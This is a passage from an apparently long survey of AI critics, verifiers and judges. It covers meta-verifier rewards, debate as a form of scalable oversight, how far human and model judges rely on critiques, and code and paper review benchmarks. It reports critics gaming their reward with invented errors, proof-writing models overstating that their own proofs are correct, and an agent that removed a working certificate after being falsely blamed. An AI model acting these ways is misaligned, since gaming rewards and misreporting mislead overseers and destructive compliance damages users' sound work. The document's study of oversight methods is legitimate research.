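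To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade a set of the critic's analyses. An analysis got a high grade if the problems it listed existed and justified its score. They trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades, and then multiplied the critic's reward by the meta-verifier's grade g:

reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × g

The critic that reported a nonexistent error in the fifth step would now receive no reward if the meta-verifier gave its analysis a 0. On proofs set aside for validation, the average grade of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate.

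This evidence is encouraging but limited. The meta-verifier supplied both the training reward and the final grades, so some of the increase could come from the critic learning to write what the meta-verifier grades highly. An average grade also doesn't measure how many individual findings were false. The accuracy of the scores did not change, so the benefit was more trustworthy explanations.

Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported problem is easier than finding one, and that models learn to do it from fewer examples. They also used the method to make the proof-writing model more honest about its own work, because it had tended to declare its proofs correct even when the separate critic could easily find flaws. In the revised training, the model writes a proof and an assessment of it, and the proof counts for 76% of the reward and the assessment for 24%. A model that writes a worthless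 proof can still earn 0.24 by accurately explaining why it fails, but it earns nothing if it claims the proof is perfect.

Critiques can also be graded by their results. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* has a model revise its answer several times in response to a critique and counts how many of the revisions are correct. This requires a way to check answers, but no expert grades of critiques. But *Critique-RL* found that rewarding corrections can make a critic too aggressive, so the reward also has to cover answers that were already right.

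A grader can be cheap for everyday code review. *HalluJudge* (2026), a study of software projects at Atlassian, tested a model that decides whether a review comment is grounded in the code. The model had an F1 score of 0.85 at an average cost of $0.009, but its assessments matched developers' preferences only 67% of the time. This is probably partly because a comment can describe the code accurately and still not be worth a developer's time.

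A grader needs testing too. Before using two models to grade explanations of bugs, Farrag tested them on 30 genuine explanations and 30 rewritten to blame an unrelated line. The graders classified all 60 correctly. However, they could see the correct program alongside the faulty one, which makes the task much easier than grading a critic's findings on new code.

### An outside test

The strongest filter is a validator, such as a test run. Zhang, Bai and colleagues turned 70 of the surviving findings into solutions and ran them through the verifiers. For example, if the auditor reported that a verifier ignored a certain mistake, they submitted a solution containing that mistake. They confirmed a finding only if the verifier scored the solution as the finding implied.

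| Result | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 36 |
| Refuted | 2 |
| Test did not run | 1 |
| Inconclusive | 31 |

Of the 38 findings with a clear result, 36 were right, a precision of 95%. This suggests the refuter had removed most of the false findings, at least among those that could be tested. The study did not test the rejected findings, so we don't know how many real faults the refuter threw away.

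The 31 inconclusive results came from a problem with the test environment. The official reference solutions did not get full marks there, so a low score for another solution would have meant little. A team should therefore check that a known good output passes before it uses a test to settle a finding.

When a critic proposes a fix, the fix can be used to test the critic's finding. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* introduced a filter that runs the original program and the critic's version on existing tests and newly generated inputs. The filter overturns the critic's rejection if the two versions behave identically, since the supposed bug then makes no difference, or if the critic's version fails where the original works.

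Farrag tried this filter on 195 rejections of supposedly correct Python programs. It overturned 62 of them, which lowered the false-alarm rate from 12.5% to 8.6%. Many of the rejections it kept were justified. It kept 82 because the critic's version of the program and the original gave different results on some input, and in 57 of those the written requirement supported the critic's version.

The filter also overturned 11 correct rejections of buggy programs. That number rose to 19 with the benchmark's original tests, some of which never ran their own checks. A broken test can therefore discard a true finding. It can also confirm a false one, as in one of Agarwal's projects, where a test program appeared to confirm a defect but had actually detected a value it had computed itself.

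The fact that a program passes some tests is weak evidence against a finding, because the tests may not include the case that fails. In Farrag's experiment, showing reviewers how a program performed on the examples in its requirement lowered false alarms by only 1.5 percentage points. A test can disprove a finding only if it checks for the failure that the finding describes.

### Findings that stay unconfirmed

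Some findings survive the refuter but can't be tested. Zhang, Bai and colleagues report these separately. Tests confirmed faults in 27 of the 82 verifiers. Including these untested findings raises the number of defective verifiers to 62. The true number may well lie between the two, but the untested findings are much weaker evidence.

Systems that store or act on findings need to keep this distinction. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that searched for mathematical proofs and saved useful results in a shared library. The system checked the agents that wrote proofs but had no comparable check for the critics. Of the 93 results added during the experiment, 24 came from critiques of rejected proofs. Some of these depended on an assumption that the critic had made only to show that a proof was wrong, and the library stored them without that context. About 12% of the library's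 answers to later provers cited at least one of the 24.

A false finding can also lead an agent to damage correct work. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) let agents reach a correct result, then falsely blamed that result for a problem. In one case, a manager blamed an error on the certificate that a website needs for secure connections. The agent responsible for the certificate found that no replacement was available and recognized that removing it would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway.

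In response to false accusations of error, the worst of the 14 models damaged correct work in 60% of runs. The tasks were deliberately difficult because the agent could never reach the evidence that would disprove the accusation. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for that evidence. A coding agent can often run a test to check an accusation, so the rate may be lower in ordinary code review.

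Mao, Qian and colleagues found that a simple rule about evidence made agents less likely to accept false blame. A gate in the software around the agent reduced the damage by 74%, but it relied on signals that the benchmark supplied and a real product might not have.

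## Giving the critique to a human or model judge

A critic can give its findings to a human or model judge, which reads them alongside the output and decides whether the output passes. False findings do less harm if the judge checks them, but a judge that simply believes the critique will repeat the critic's mistakes.

### Early evidence from summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained an OpenAI language model on human-written critiques. Reviewers then read short summaries, each covering one aspect of a longer text, such as the setting of a story, and had to list as many flaws as they could. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could copy, edit or ignore.

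Reviewers who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and many were omissions, but the reviewers also found more serious ones.

Some of these extra flaws might have been false. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw hidden in each. These writers then went through the reviewers' lists.

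| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Listed flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid flaws listed per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The share of listed flaws that were valid hardly changed, but the lists were longer, so by these figures the number of invalid flaws per summary also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39. Every summary in this test had a flaw, so it can't measure how often a critique leads people to reject a sound summary.

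A judge who relies on written critiques may also miss flaws that the critic model can detect but not explain. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models recognized flawed answers with how well they described the flaws. The models seemed to recognize some flaws they could not describe, and larger models did not clearly narrow the gap between recognizing and describing flaws.

Giving people critiques makes sense only if checking a critique is easier than finding the flaw. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) offers some evidence that it is. On mathematics questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, a small model answered 46.1% correctly. People who critiqued its answers were right 53.1% of the time, and people who assessed its critiques were right 56.3%. These gains are modest, and people who assess a critique have more material to work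 from.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

CriticGPT, which OpenAI described in June 2024, applied the idea to code. McAleese and colleagues needed to know what a good critique should find, so they began by creating errors:

1. Contractors edited ChatGPT's programs to insert subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this.
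2. The contractors compared four critiques of each altered program, three from models and one made from their own bug descriptions. They rated each critique's accuracy and coverage, and gave it an overall rating.
3. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings.
4. They used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

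A final step searches for a good critique each time the critic runs. A critique consists of passages quoted from the program, each with a comment. The search forces the critic to start by quoting a passage, generates four versions, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then makes the critic quote another passage and generates four continuations of each. After three rounds of this, there are 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques, and the search picks the one with the highest value of

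reward-model score + λ × number of quoted passages

A larger λ favors longer critiques, so OpenAI could change the balance between real and invented bugs without retraining the critic. The standard setting produced about four comments per critique.

### CriticGPT compared with paid reviewers

Contractors compared critiques without knowing who or what had written each one. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on programs with naturally occurring errors, and more than 80% of the time on programs with inserted bugs. CriticGPT also found substantially more of the inserted bugs than the paid reviewers did.

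The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews, followed by gaps in knowledge, such as of particular software libraries. They think some people could outperform the models. A person had already noticed the natural errors, so the test provides little evidence about errors that people tend to miss.

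In another test, the reviewers started with CriticGPT's comments filled in. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. These teams wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT alone. They reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT, but more than people working alone. The reviewers therefore filtered CriticGPT's comments, like the refuters described earlier, but let some false findings through.

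### Answers that a first reviewer called flawless

McAleese and colleagues ran the closest test of whether a critic finds errors that a judge has missed. They gave CriticGPT answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless". Most of the answers were not about code, although CriticGPT had been trained on code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

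The 6% applies to "flawless" answers in general, but the 24% applies only to those that CriticGPT had flagged. Suppose there are 1,000 "flawless" answers. Reviewers who rerated all of them without critiques would find about 60 bad ones. If the critic flagged 250, reviewers would also find 60, but after rereading only a quarter of the answers. If it flagged 500, they would find 120. The critic clearly helped reviewers choose which answers to reread, but whether it also helped them find more bad ones depends on how many it flagged.

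The critiques may also have swayed the reviewers. The reviewers did not accept every critique, since they left 76% of the flagged answers without a substantially lower rating, but some of the lower ratings may have come from persuasive critiques of sound answers. To check for this, other people could rate the same flagged answers without seeing the critiques, and experts or tests could then settle the disagreements.

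When the researchers prioritized answers whose critiques scored highly with the reward model, reviewers were more likely to find a problem, and fewer of the critiques contained invented problems.

### When people rely on AI too much

Recent experiments show that people often follow an AI's judgment even when it is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to check sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker had already searched for evidence, explained its reasoning and given a verdict. The table shows how often people were right on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker had low confidence. The fact-checker's own verdicts were right for 60.5% of these sentences.

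| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than no help |
| Two opposing cases | No significant change | No significant change |

Showing everything helped people most when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Accuracy rose by about 15 points on 60.5% of the sentences, which would have added about nine points overall, but losses on the other sentences must have canceled most of that gain. Showing only the evidence raised accuracy significantly, to 73.3%.

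Although this was fact-checking rather than a search for flaws, critics could present their findings in the same way. For the file function, the critic would show the reviewer the path `/safedir_old/salaries.txt` and the result of opening it, without adding "critical security flaw, reject".

The best way to present findings may change as reviewers improve. When Jain, Bridgers and colleagues repeated the experiment with more practiced raters, the evidence no longer helped. Raters were less accurate when they saw the AI's verdict and confidence along with its reasoning than when they had no help.

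*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found less harm. Its participants saw a model's two most likely answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, when it was wrong. Two candidates may be less misleading than a single verdict, because people still have to choose. But seeing the model's answers directly still led people to adopt wrong ones more often than not.

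A shared critique can also make several judges less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small experiment in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The averages are similar (5.25 and 5.75), but the scores given after reading the critique are much closer together. With one paper and four raters, this could be chance, or the critique may have given the raters useful information that they all recognized. Even so, a team that counts votes would be wrong to treat four reactions to one critique as four independent reviews.

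A simple precaution is to have each reviewer record a verdict before seeing the critique. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues cite earlier work in which this reduced over-reliance on AI advice. This precaution also lets the team see which verdicts the critique changed and check those first.

### When a model is the judge

Model judges can also rely too much on a critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with a setup in which the proposer defended its solution with no critic.

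Adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for identifying correct and incorrect solutions) by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models. With the critic, the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

With the other two pairs, the critic made no significant difference, and the judges checked less of the work themselves. When gpt-oss-20B was the judge, the share of its correct verdicts backed by its own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. It was summarizing the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The critics in these two pairs were also no better than their judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the experiment can't show which problem mattered more.

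Even in the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. The judge seems to have adopted the critic's verdicts without improving on them much. A developer should therefore check whether the critic's verdicts are good enough on their own before adding a judge.

A poor critique may also mislead the judge that wrote it. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared judges that wrote a critique before their verdict with judges that wrote it afterwards. Models trained on the verdicts generally performed best when the verdict came first. One suggested explanation is that an inaccurate critique can anchor a weaker judge's verdict. This conflicts with Mahmud's study of circuit designs, where weaker reviewers were more accurate when they gave their reason first. However, Mahmud's study measured the accuracy of verdicts, while the 2026 paper measured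 their usefulness for training, and less accurate verdicts can still be more useful for training.

### Adding a defender

A judge who hears only from a critic may miss errors in the criticism. One proposed solution is to add a defender. If the critic says that the file function will open files in `/safedir_old`, the defender might reply that the server has no such folder. The judge can check this by listing the folders. But the function could still be unsafe even if the defender is right, because someone might create that folder later.

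Giving the critique to a judge resembles debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks the winner. According to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the main assumption is that finding a flaw in a false statement is often easier than verifying a true one. If refuting a lie is easier than defending it, the best strategy for both sides may be to tell the truth.

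*FindTheFlaws* also describes how this could fail. A model may recognize the right answer from patterns it can't explain, such as when it predicts the next word in a document. If another answer is easier to defend, training the model to win debates could teach it to choose that one. Debate experiments also tend to measure whether the judge reached the right verdict, and rarely whether it found the real flaw.

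### Recent tests of debate with human judges

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this. They gave 192 people four questions each, on law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants could question a GPT model that they knew was usually right, and that answered three of the four questions correctly. Half the participants first read a model's arguments for both possible answers.

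The arguments made people less likely to defer to the model. When the model was wrong, people who had read the arguments were more accurate than those who had not, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. Overall, the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without them. The model alone achieved 75%. These were older models, and stronger ones might argue better for either side.

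Debate did better in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed.

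Reading a debate significantly raised the judges' accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The difference between the groups is less impressive than the first result suggests, because the debate group started below 50%, where even answering again at random would have raised its accuracy, and finished only about nine points above the comparison group.

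Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. Combining their separate judgments, with more weight for confident judges, gave 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also found that people's confidence after a debate helped predict whether their judgments were right. Overall, 61.3% of judgments were right, compared with 75.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. About 28% of judgments were that confident, so a team that accepted only those would need another way to settle most cases.

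### Recent tests of debate with model judges

Results were less consistent when models judged the same debates. The table shows how often six of the models, given no beliefs in advance, picked the correct claim before and after reading a debate.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
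| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Most judges already knew most of the answers, so debate had few opportunities to help them and more to confuse them. The two newest judges in the table improved. Current models may do even better, but the study did not test them.

Another part of the study shows that hearing two sides helps but has limits. The researchers put either a correct or a mistaken general belief about each topic into Claude Sonnet 4's instructions.

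| Belief in the instructions | Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | One adviser | 92% | 75% |
| Correct | Debate | 91% | 93% |
| Mistaken | One adviser | 11% | 21% |
| Mistaken | Debate | 13% | 8% |

A single adviser talked many well-informed judges out of the right answer. Debate prevented this, but it also kept mistaken judges from being corrected. Given arguments for both sides, the judge model may have favored whichever side matched its instructions. A defender could therefore protect sound outputs from false criticism, but it could also help a lenient judge dismiss true criticism.

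### Is a defender worth the cost?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also tested whether a longer exchange helps. The judge saw either just the solution and the critic's opening position, or those plus an argument between the proposer and the critic. For the pairs in which the critic helped, the judge reached the same verdict in both versions 94% to 99% of the time and was equally accurate. A single critique therefore gave nearly all the benefit with less computation.

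Kumar, Nargund and Sridhar (2025), in *CourtEval*, found some benefit from a defender when models rate the quality of text. In their system, a grader gives a score, a critic attacks it, and a defender responds to the critic. The grader then revises the score, and the process can repeat.

In one example, people had rated a summary's coherence 2 out of 5. The grader gave it 3, the critic argued for 1, and the defender said the critic was too harsh and suggested 2, which the grader accepted. In another example, people had also given a 2, and the critic correctly argued for lowering the score from 3 to 2. The defender argued for keeping the 3, but the grader sided with the critic.

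Kumar and colleagues tested the system on 1,600 news summaries with human ratings. The table shows the average correlation between its scores and the human ratings when GPT-4o played all the roles.

| Method | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| One judge | 0.517 |
| Judge and critic | 0.592 |
| Judge, critic and defender | 0.621 |

The critic accounts for most of the improvement over a single judge in correlation with human ratings. Adding the defender raised the correlation by a further 0.029, and the gain was similar with three other models. However, the critic-only method was a separate system, so other differences may have contributed to this gain. The correlations also don't show whether the system finds more errors.

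One round takes about three times as long as using a single judge. Results improved for up to four rounds, which take about 12 times as long. A developer could use the same computing time for several independent reviews instead, but Kumar and colleagues did not compare the two approaches.

The critics' instructions may explain why the two studies disagree. CourtEval tells its critic to challenge the score "as thoroughly as possible", so the critic will often attack a reasonable score, and the defender can correct this. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic could agree with a correct solution, so a defender had less false criticism to answer. If this explanation is right, letting the critic agree may solve the problem with less compute than adding a defender.

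### A critic that made a search worse

Critiques can do more damage when they influence a series of decisions. *The Critic Can Hurt* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied automated searches for good machine-learning models. Each search could try eight of 96 configurations, such as different model types and settings. After each try, a language-model critic assessed the results so far and chose the next configuration. Without the critic, the search chose at random. In both cases, the search kept the best configuration it had found.

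The search did worse than random on seven of eight datasets when the critic was Llama-3.1-8B, a small 2024 model. The researchers measured performance by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC typically dropped by about 0.03, but on one dataset it fell from 0.93 to 0.68.

Keeping the best result protects the search from bad configurations, because the search can score and discard them. But nothing scores the critique. If the critic keeps recommending the wrong type of model, it can use up all eight tries without making the best result any worse.

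Du and colleagues confirmed this by adding errors to a good search strategy. Random errors did little harm, even when they were frequent, because a random choice sometimes turns out well. Errors that consistently pointed in a bad direction were costly. In a simplified model, a critic can help only if

q(m − 1) > β

One way to derive this is to assume that a good critique, which occurs with probability q, is worth m random tries. A misleading critique, which occurs with probability β, is worth none, and any other critique is worth one. A round is then worth qm + (1 − q − β) random tries on average, which is more than one only if q(m − 1) > β. If 10% of critiques are good and each is worth three random tries, the critic does harm when more than 20% are misleading.

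Stronger critics usually did less harm. The table covers six of the datasets.

| Critic | Datasets on which it did worse than random | Largest loss in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.245 |
| Ministral-14B | 3 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 0.007 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 0.031 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0.001 |

The setup left the critics little chance to help, because random search already came within 0.008 of the best possible result on every dataset. When the researchers expanded the search to 250 configurations and 20 tries, the small critic's harm almost disappeared on the three datasets they tested. A single model call both wrote the critique and chose the next configuration, so some of the loss may come from poor choices rather than poor criticism.

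Du and colleagues also tested a filter that uses the scores from earlier tries to decide whether to follow the critic. The filter reduced the average loss but did not guarantee a result as good as random search on every dataset. A developer who adds a critic to such a loop should therefore also run the loop without it, on the same budget, to see whether the critic helps.

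## What critics find and miss in code and research papers

Finding flaws is harder in long, real work than in a short program or summary. A research paper may define a symbol on page 3 and misuse it on page 20, and a change to one file may break code in another. Several studies from 2026 tested critics on such work, mostly by counting how many known flaws the critics found.

### Errors inserted into research papers

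Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, took 74 papers from eight fields, including genomics, econometrics and machine learning, and inserted four kinds of error:

- **Local mathematical edits**, such as a flipped sign or a changed subscript.
- **False claims** about theory or results.
- **Faulty reasoning**, such as a circular argument or a missing case in a proof.
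- **Experimental errors**, such as reversing cause and effect or misinterpreting a result.

A program picked out places where an error could go, and a language model wrote the altered text. A second model then rejected edits that looked like typos or left the paper correct. The most expensive critics reviewed only 24 of the papers, three from each field, and the detection rates given here are for those 24.

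The best system was OpenAIReview, which comes from a University of Chicago lab, not OpenAI. It splits a paper into passages and reviews them in order. For each passage, the model also sees the neighboring passages and a running summary of the definitions, equations, assumptions and claims so far. A separate call then updates the summary. At the end, the system merges comments about the same problem.

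The prompt lists things to check in every passage, such as inconsistent notation and overstated claims. The list resembles a rubric, but the model uses it to guide its search, not to assign scores. The prompt also includes an instruction to drop a concern if the surrounding text resolves it.

The table compares OpenAIReview with a single prompt that asks for all the problems in the paper at once. Both used GPT-5.5.

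| Inserted error | Found with one prompt | Found passage by passage |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental errors | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| False claims | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Local mathematical edits | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| All | 59.8% | 71.6% |

Reading passage by passage helped most with errors in the text and hardly at all with errors inside an equation. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a running summary adds little when the error is visible within a single passage. That doesn't explain why the critics missed more than half of the equation errors. One possible reason is that the models ran without extended reasoning mode, which might have helped with the algebra. Newer models would probably find more of these errors.

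The choice of model mattered more than whether it reviewed a paper with a single prompt or passage by passage. GPT-5.5 found more errors with a single prompt than any of the four cheaper models found passage by passage. The best of those four, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found 31.0% of the errors with a single prompt and 55.8% passage by passage.

Some of the gain comes from writing more comments. On a separate set of conference papers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote about 13 comments per paper when it reviewed passage by passage and about four when it used one prompt. Two other review systems, 'coarse and the commercial Reviewer3, usually report only the five to ten most important problems. 'coarse found 20.7% of the inserted errors and Reviewer3 found 26.5%, though 'coarse ran only on the cheaper models. An author who wants a short list of serious problems might still prefer one of these two systems.

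Pooling the findings of all six models under OpenAIReview raised the detection rate to 83.3%, but the study did not measure how many false findings this added. On the conference papers, the six models together wrote about 77 comments per paper before merging, four times as many as GPT-5.5 alone.

Nguyen and colleagues also cite two related benchmarks, FLAWS and SPECS, which insert errors into papers from the machine-learning conference ICML and the AI conference AAAI.

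### Telling stronger papers from weaker ones

A list of findings can serve as a crude score if weaker papers attract more comments. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on papers submitted to two machine-learning conferences in 2021 and 2022. They paired a stronger paper with a weaker one and counted the critic as right if it wrote more comments on the weaker one, so random guessing would be right half the time.

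OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 was right for 83% of pairs. It wrote an average of 22.2 comments on the weaker papers and 15.8 on the stronger ones. The result depended on how the researchers defined a strong paper.

| Stronger papers | Weaker papers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reviewers' scores | Lowest reviewers' scores | 94% |
| Most citations per year | Rejected and not published elsewhere | 87% |
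| Awards, talks or other highlights | Rejected | 66% |
| Awards, with high citations and scores | Rejected, with low scores | 84% |

The 66% result has a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 89%, so it could be due to chance. The other comparisons mostly use papers from the extremes, which are easier to tell apart than two borderline submissions. The models may also have learned during training which of these papers became famous. The test shows that comment counts carry some information about quality, but not that a conference could use them to decide which papers to accept.

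Human reviewers and the AI systems often commented on different things. Per paper, both commented on about seven paragraphs, only people commented on nine, and only the AI systems commented on 15. People wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about novelty and other issues that concern the whole paper. A conference that replaced its reviewers with these AI systems would therefore lose much of the discussion of whether the work is worth publishing.

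### What users thought of the comments

Nguyen and colleagues also offered the public OpenAIReview, running on Claude Opus 4.6, and analyzed 1,360 reviews. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. A language model sorted the disliked comments by probable reason for the dislike, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels.

| Reason for the dislike | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | 109 | 38.5% |
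| Correct, but the author dismissed it | 63 | 22.3% |
| Trivial complaint | 49 | 17.3% |
| Unreasonable request for detail | 43 | 15.2% |
| Error in reading the file | 18 | 6.4% |
| Unclear | 1 | 0.4% |

We can't estimate the comments' precision from these votes, because users voted on only 2.5% of the comments and may have done so mostly when one was especially helpful or annoying. Users could also mark a comment as resolved, but that isn't good evidence of quality either. They resolved 41% of the disliked comments and only 24% of the liked ones, probably because resolving a comment was also a way to dismiss it.

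### Defects in software changes

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested code critics on natural defects. They took bugs that developers of open-source Python projects had fixed, traced each bug's faulty lines back to the change that introduced them, and had the critic review that change. The main test had 174 such changes, each with one known defect.

The critics reviewed the change either once or twice, using the second pass to look for bugs they had missed and revise their review. They could not run code or use tools. Three language models judged whether each comment identified the known defect, made some other useful point or was noise. The table shows the average of their judgments and the results for Google's commercial reviewer.

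| Critic | Known defects found | Comments judged useful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one review | 28.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.2, with rereading | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, one review | 23.4% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, with rereading | 33.7% | 72.6% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | 78.0% |

The best critics found about a third of the defects, which is better than it seems because the projects had accepted every one of these changes with the defect in it. The critics did better on the most serious defects. With rereading, GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of the high-severity defects and 27.0% of the medium-severity ones. However, the bugs and their fixes are public, so the models may have seen some in training.

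The usefulness figures are much less reliable. When three models judged the same comments from a single GPT-5-mini review, DeepSeek V4 Flash rated 36.6% of them useful, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated 74.8% and GPT-5.4 rated 95.5%. The judging prompt described the known bug but did not include the code under review, so judges had no good way to check a comment about a different bug. The prompt also limited the "noise" label to comments that were really annoying or unhelpful.

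This makes it hard to tell whether rereading adds false findings. The rereading prompt favored reporting a possible bug over missing a real one, which should encourage false alarms. *CR-Bench* (2026), the first version of the benchmark, found that rereading caught more defects but added a lot of noise, especially with GPT-5-mini. Pereira and colleagues found no such increase in noise, but judges who couldn't see the code may have missed it.

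*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) introduced c-CRAB, a benchmark that measures whether critics raise the same issues as human reviewers. Current tools, including Claude Code and Codex, identified only about 40% of those issues. A low score doesn't necessarily mean a poor review, since a critic gets no credit for finding a serious bug that the human reviewers missed.

### How the Claude Code team reviews code

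Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes the checks that a change goes through:

1. Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh session before anyone formally proposes it.
2. Several agents search the proposed change for bugs in parallel. Other agents, called verifiers, vote on each finding, and the system ranks the survivors by severity.
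3. A separate review looks for security flaws. Open findings from either review block the change.
4. A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether no person, one person or two people must approve the change. Some parts of the code always need a person.
5. The automatic checks run again before the change joins the main code, and Anthropic's employees use the new version before the public does.

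From June to September 2026, the number of accepted changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes in total.

The team had no control group, so it can't credit the fall to the critics. The models writing the code may have improved over those months, or the changes may have become smaller. The team can also switch off a faulty feature without reverting the change behind it, so the figure may miss some bad changes. The team could learn more by turning off the verifiers for a random sample of low-risk changes and comparing the results.

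According to paddo, the team also turns every past incident into a test for the reviewer, and keeps a new prompt or model only if it raises the score. These tests directly measure whether the reviewer would have caught bugs that mattered, but they cover only bugs that someone eventually noticed.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. InfoQ also mentions a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

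Such findings can be valuable. Anthropic reports that its reviewer, while checking a change to the open-source storage system TrueNAS, found an old bug in neighboring code that kept erasing stored encryption keys. But an author who wants to finish a small change may not want a list of the program's other problems.

### Bugs that maintainers fixed later

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had ten models, working as agents, search for bugs in 20 software projects as they stood on January 1, 2025. It collected 2,457 bugs that were already present on that date and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months.

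An agent told to search a whole project at once found less than 1% of these bugs. So the researchers split each project into small groups of files and gave each group to a separate session, which could still look at the rest of the project. This raised the detection rate about tenfold. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and reasoning effort | Findings | Detection rate | Precision | Cost |
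|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 2,027 | 5.3% | 6.5% | $8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, extra high | 6,636 | 17.3% | 7.1% | $131 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, high | 5,019 | 15.2% | 8.1% | $73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 3,903 | 11.4% | 7.5% | $276 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 8,285 | 20.8% | 6.7% | $1,185 |

More effort led to more findings and a higher detection rate but barely changed precision, the share of findings that match a bug the maintainers fixed. By this measure, more than 90% of the findings were false.

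Most of the findings that matched no known fix were probably still real bugs. Paina and colleagues had other agents check 100 findings from each of nine models by trying to trigger each bug in the old version of the code. The agents confirmed 84% of the unmatched findings. A person graded 180 of the findings without seeing the agents' verdicts, and agreed with the agents on 93% of those that both could settle.

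When labels are incomplete, the precision that a benchmark reports is

measured precision = true precision × share of the true findings that have a label

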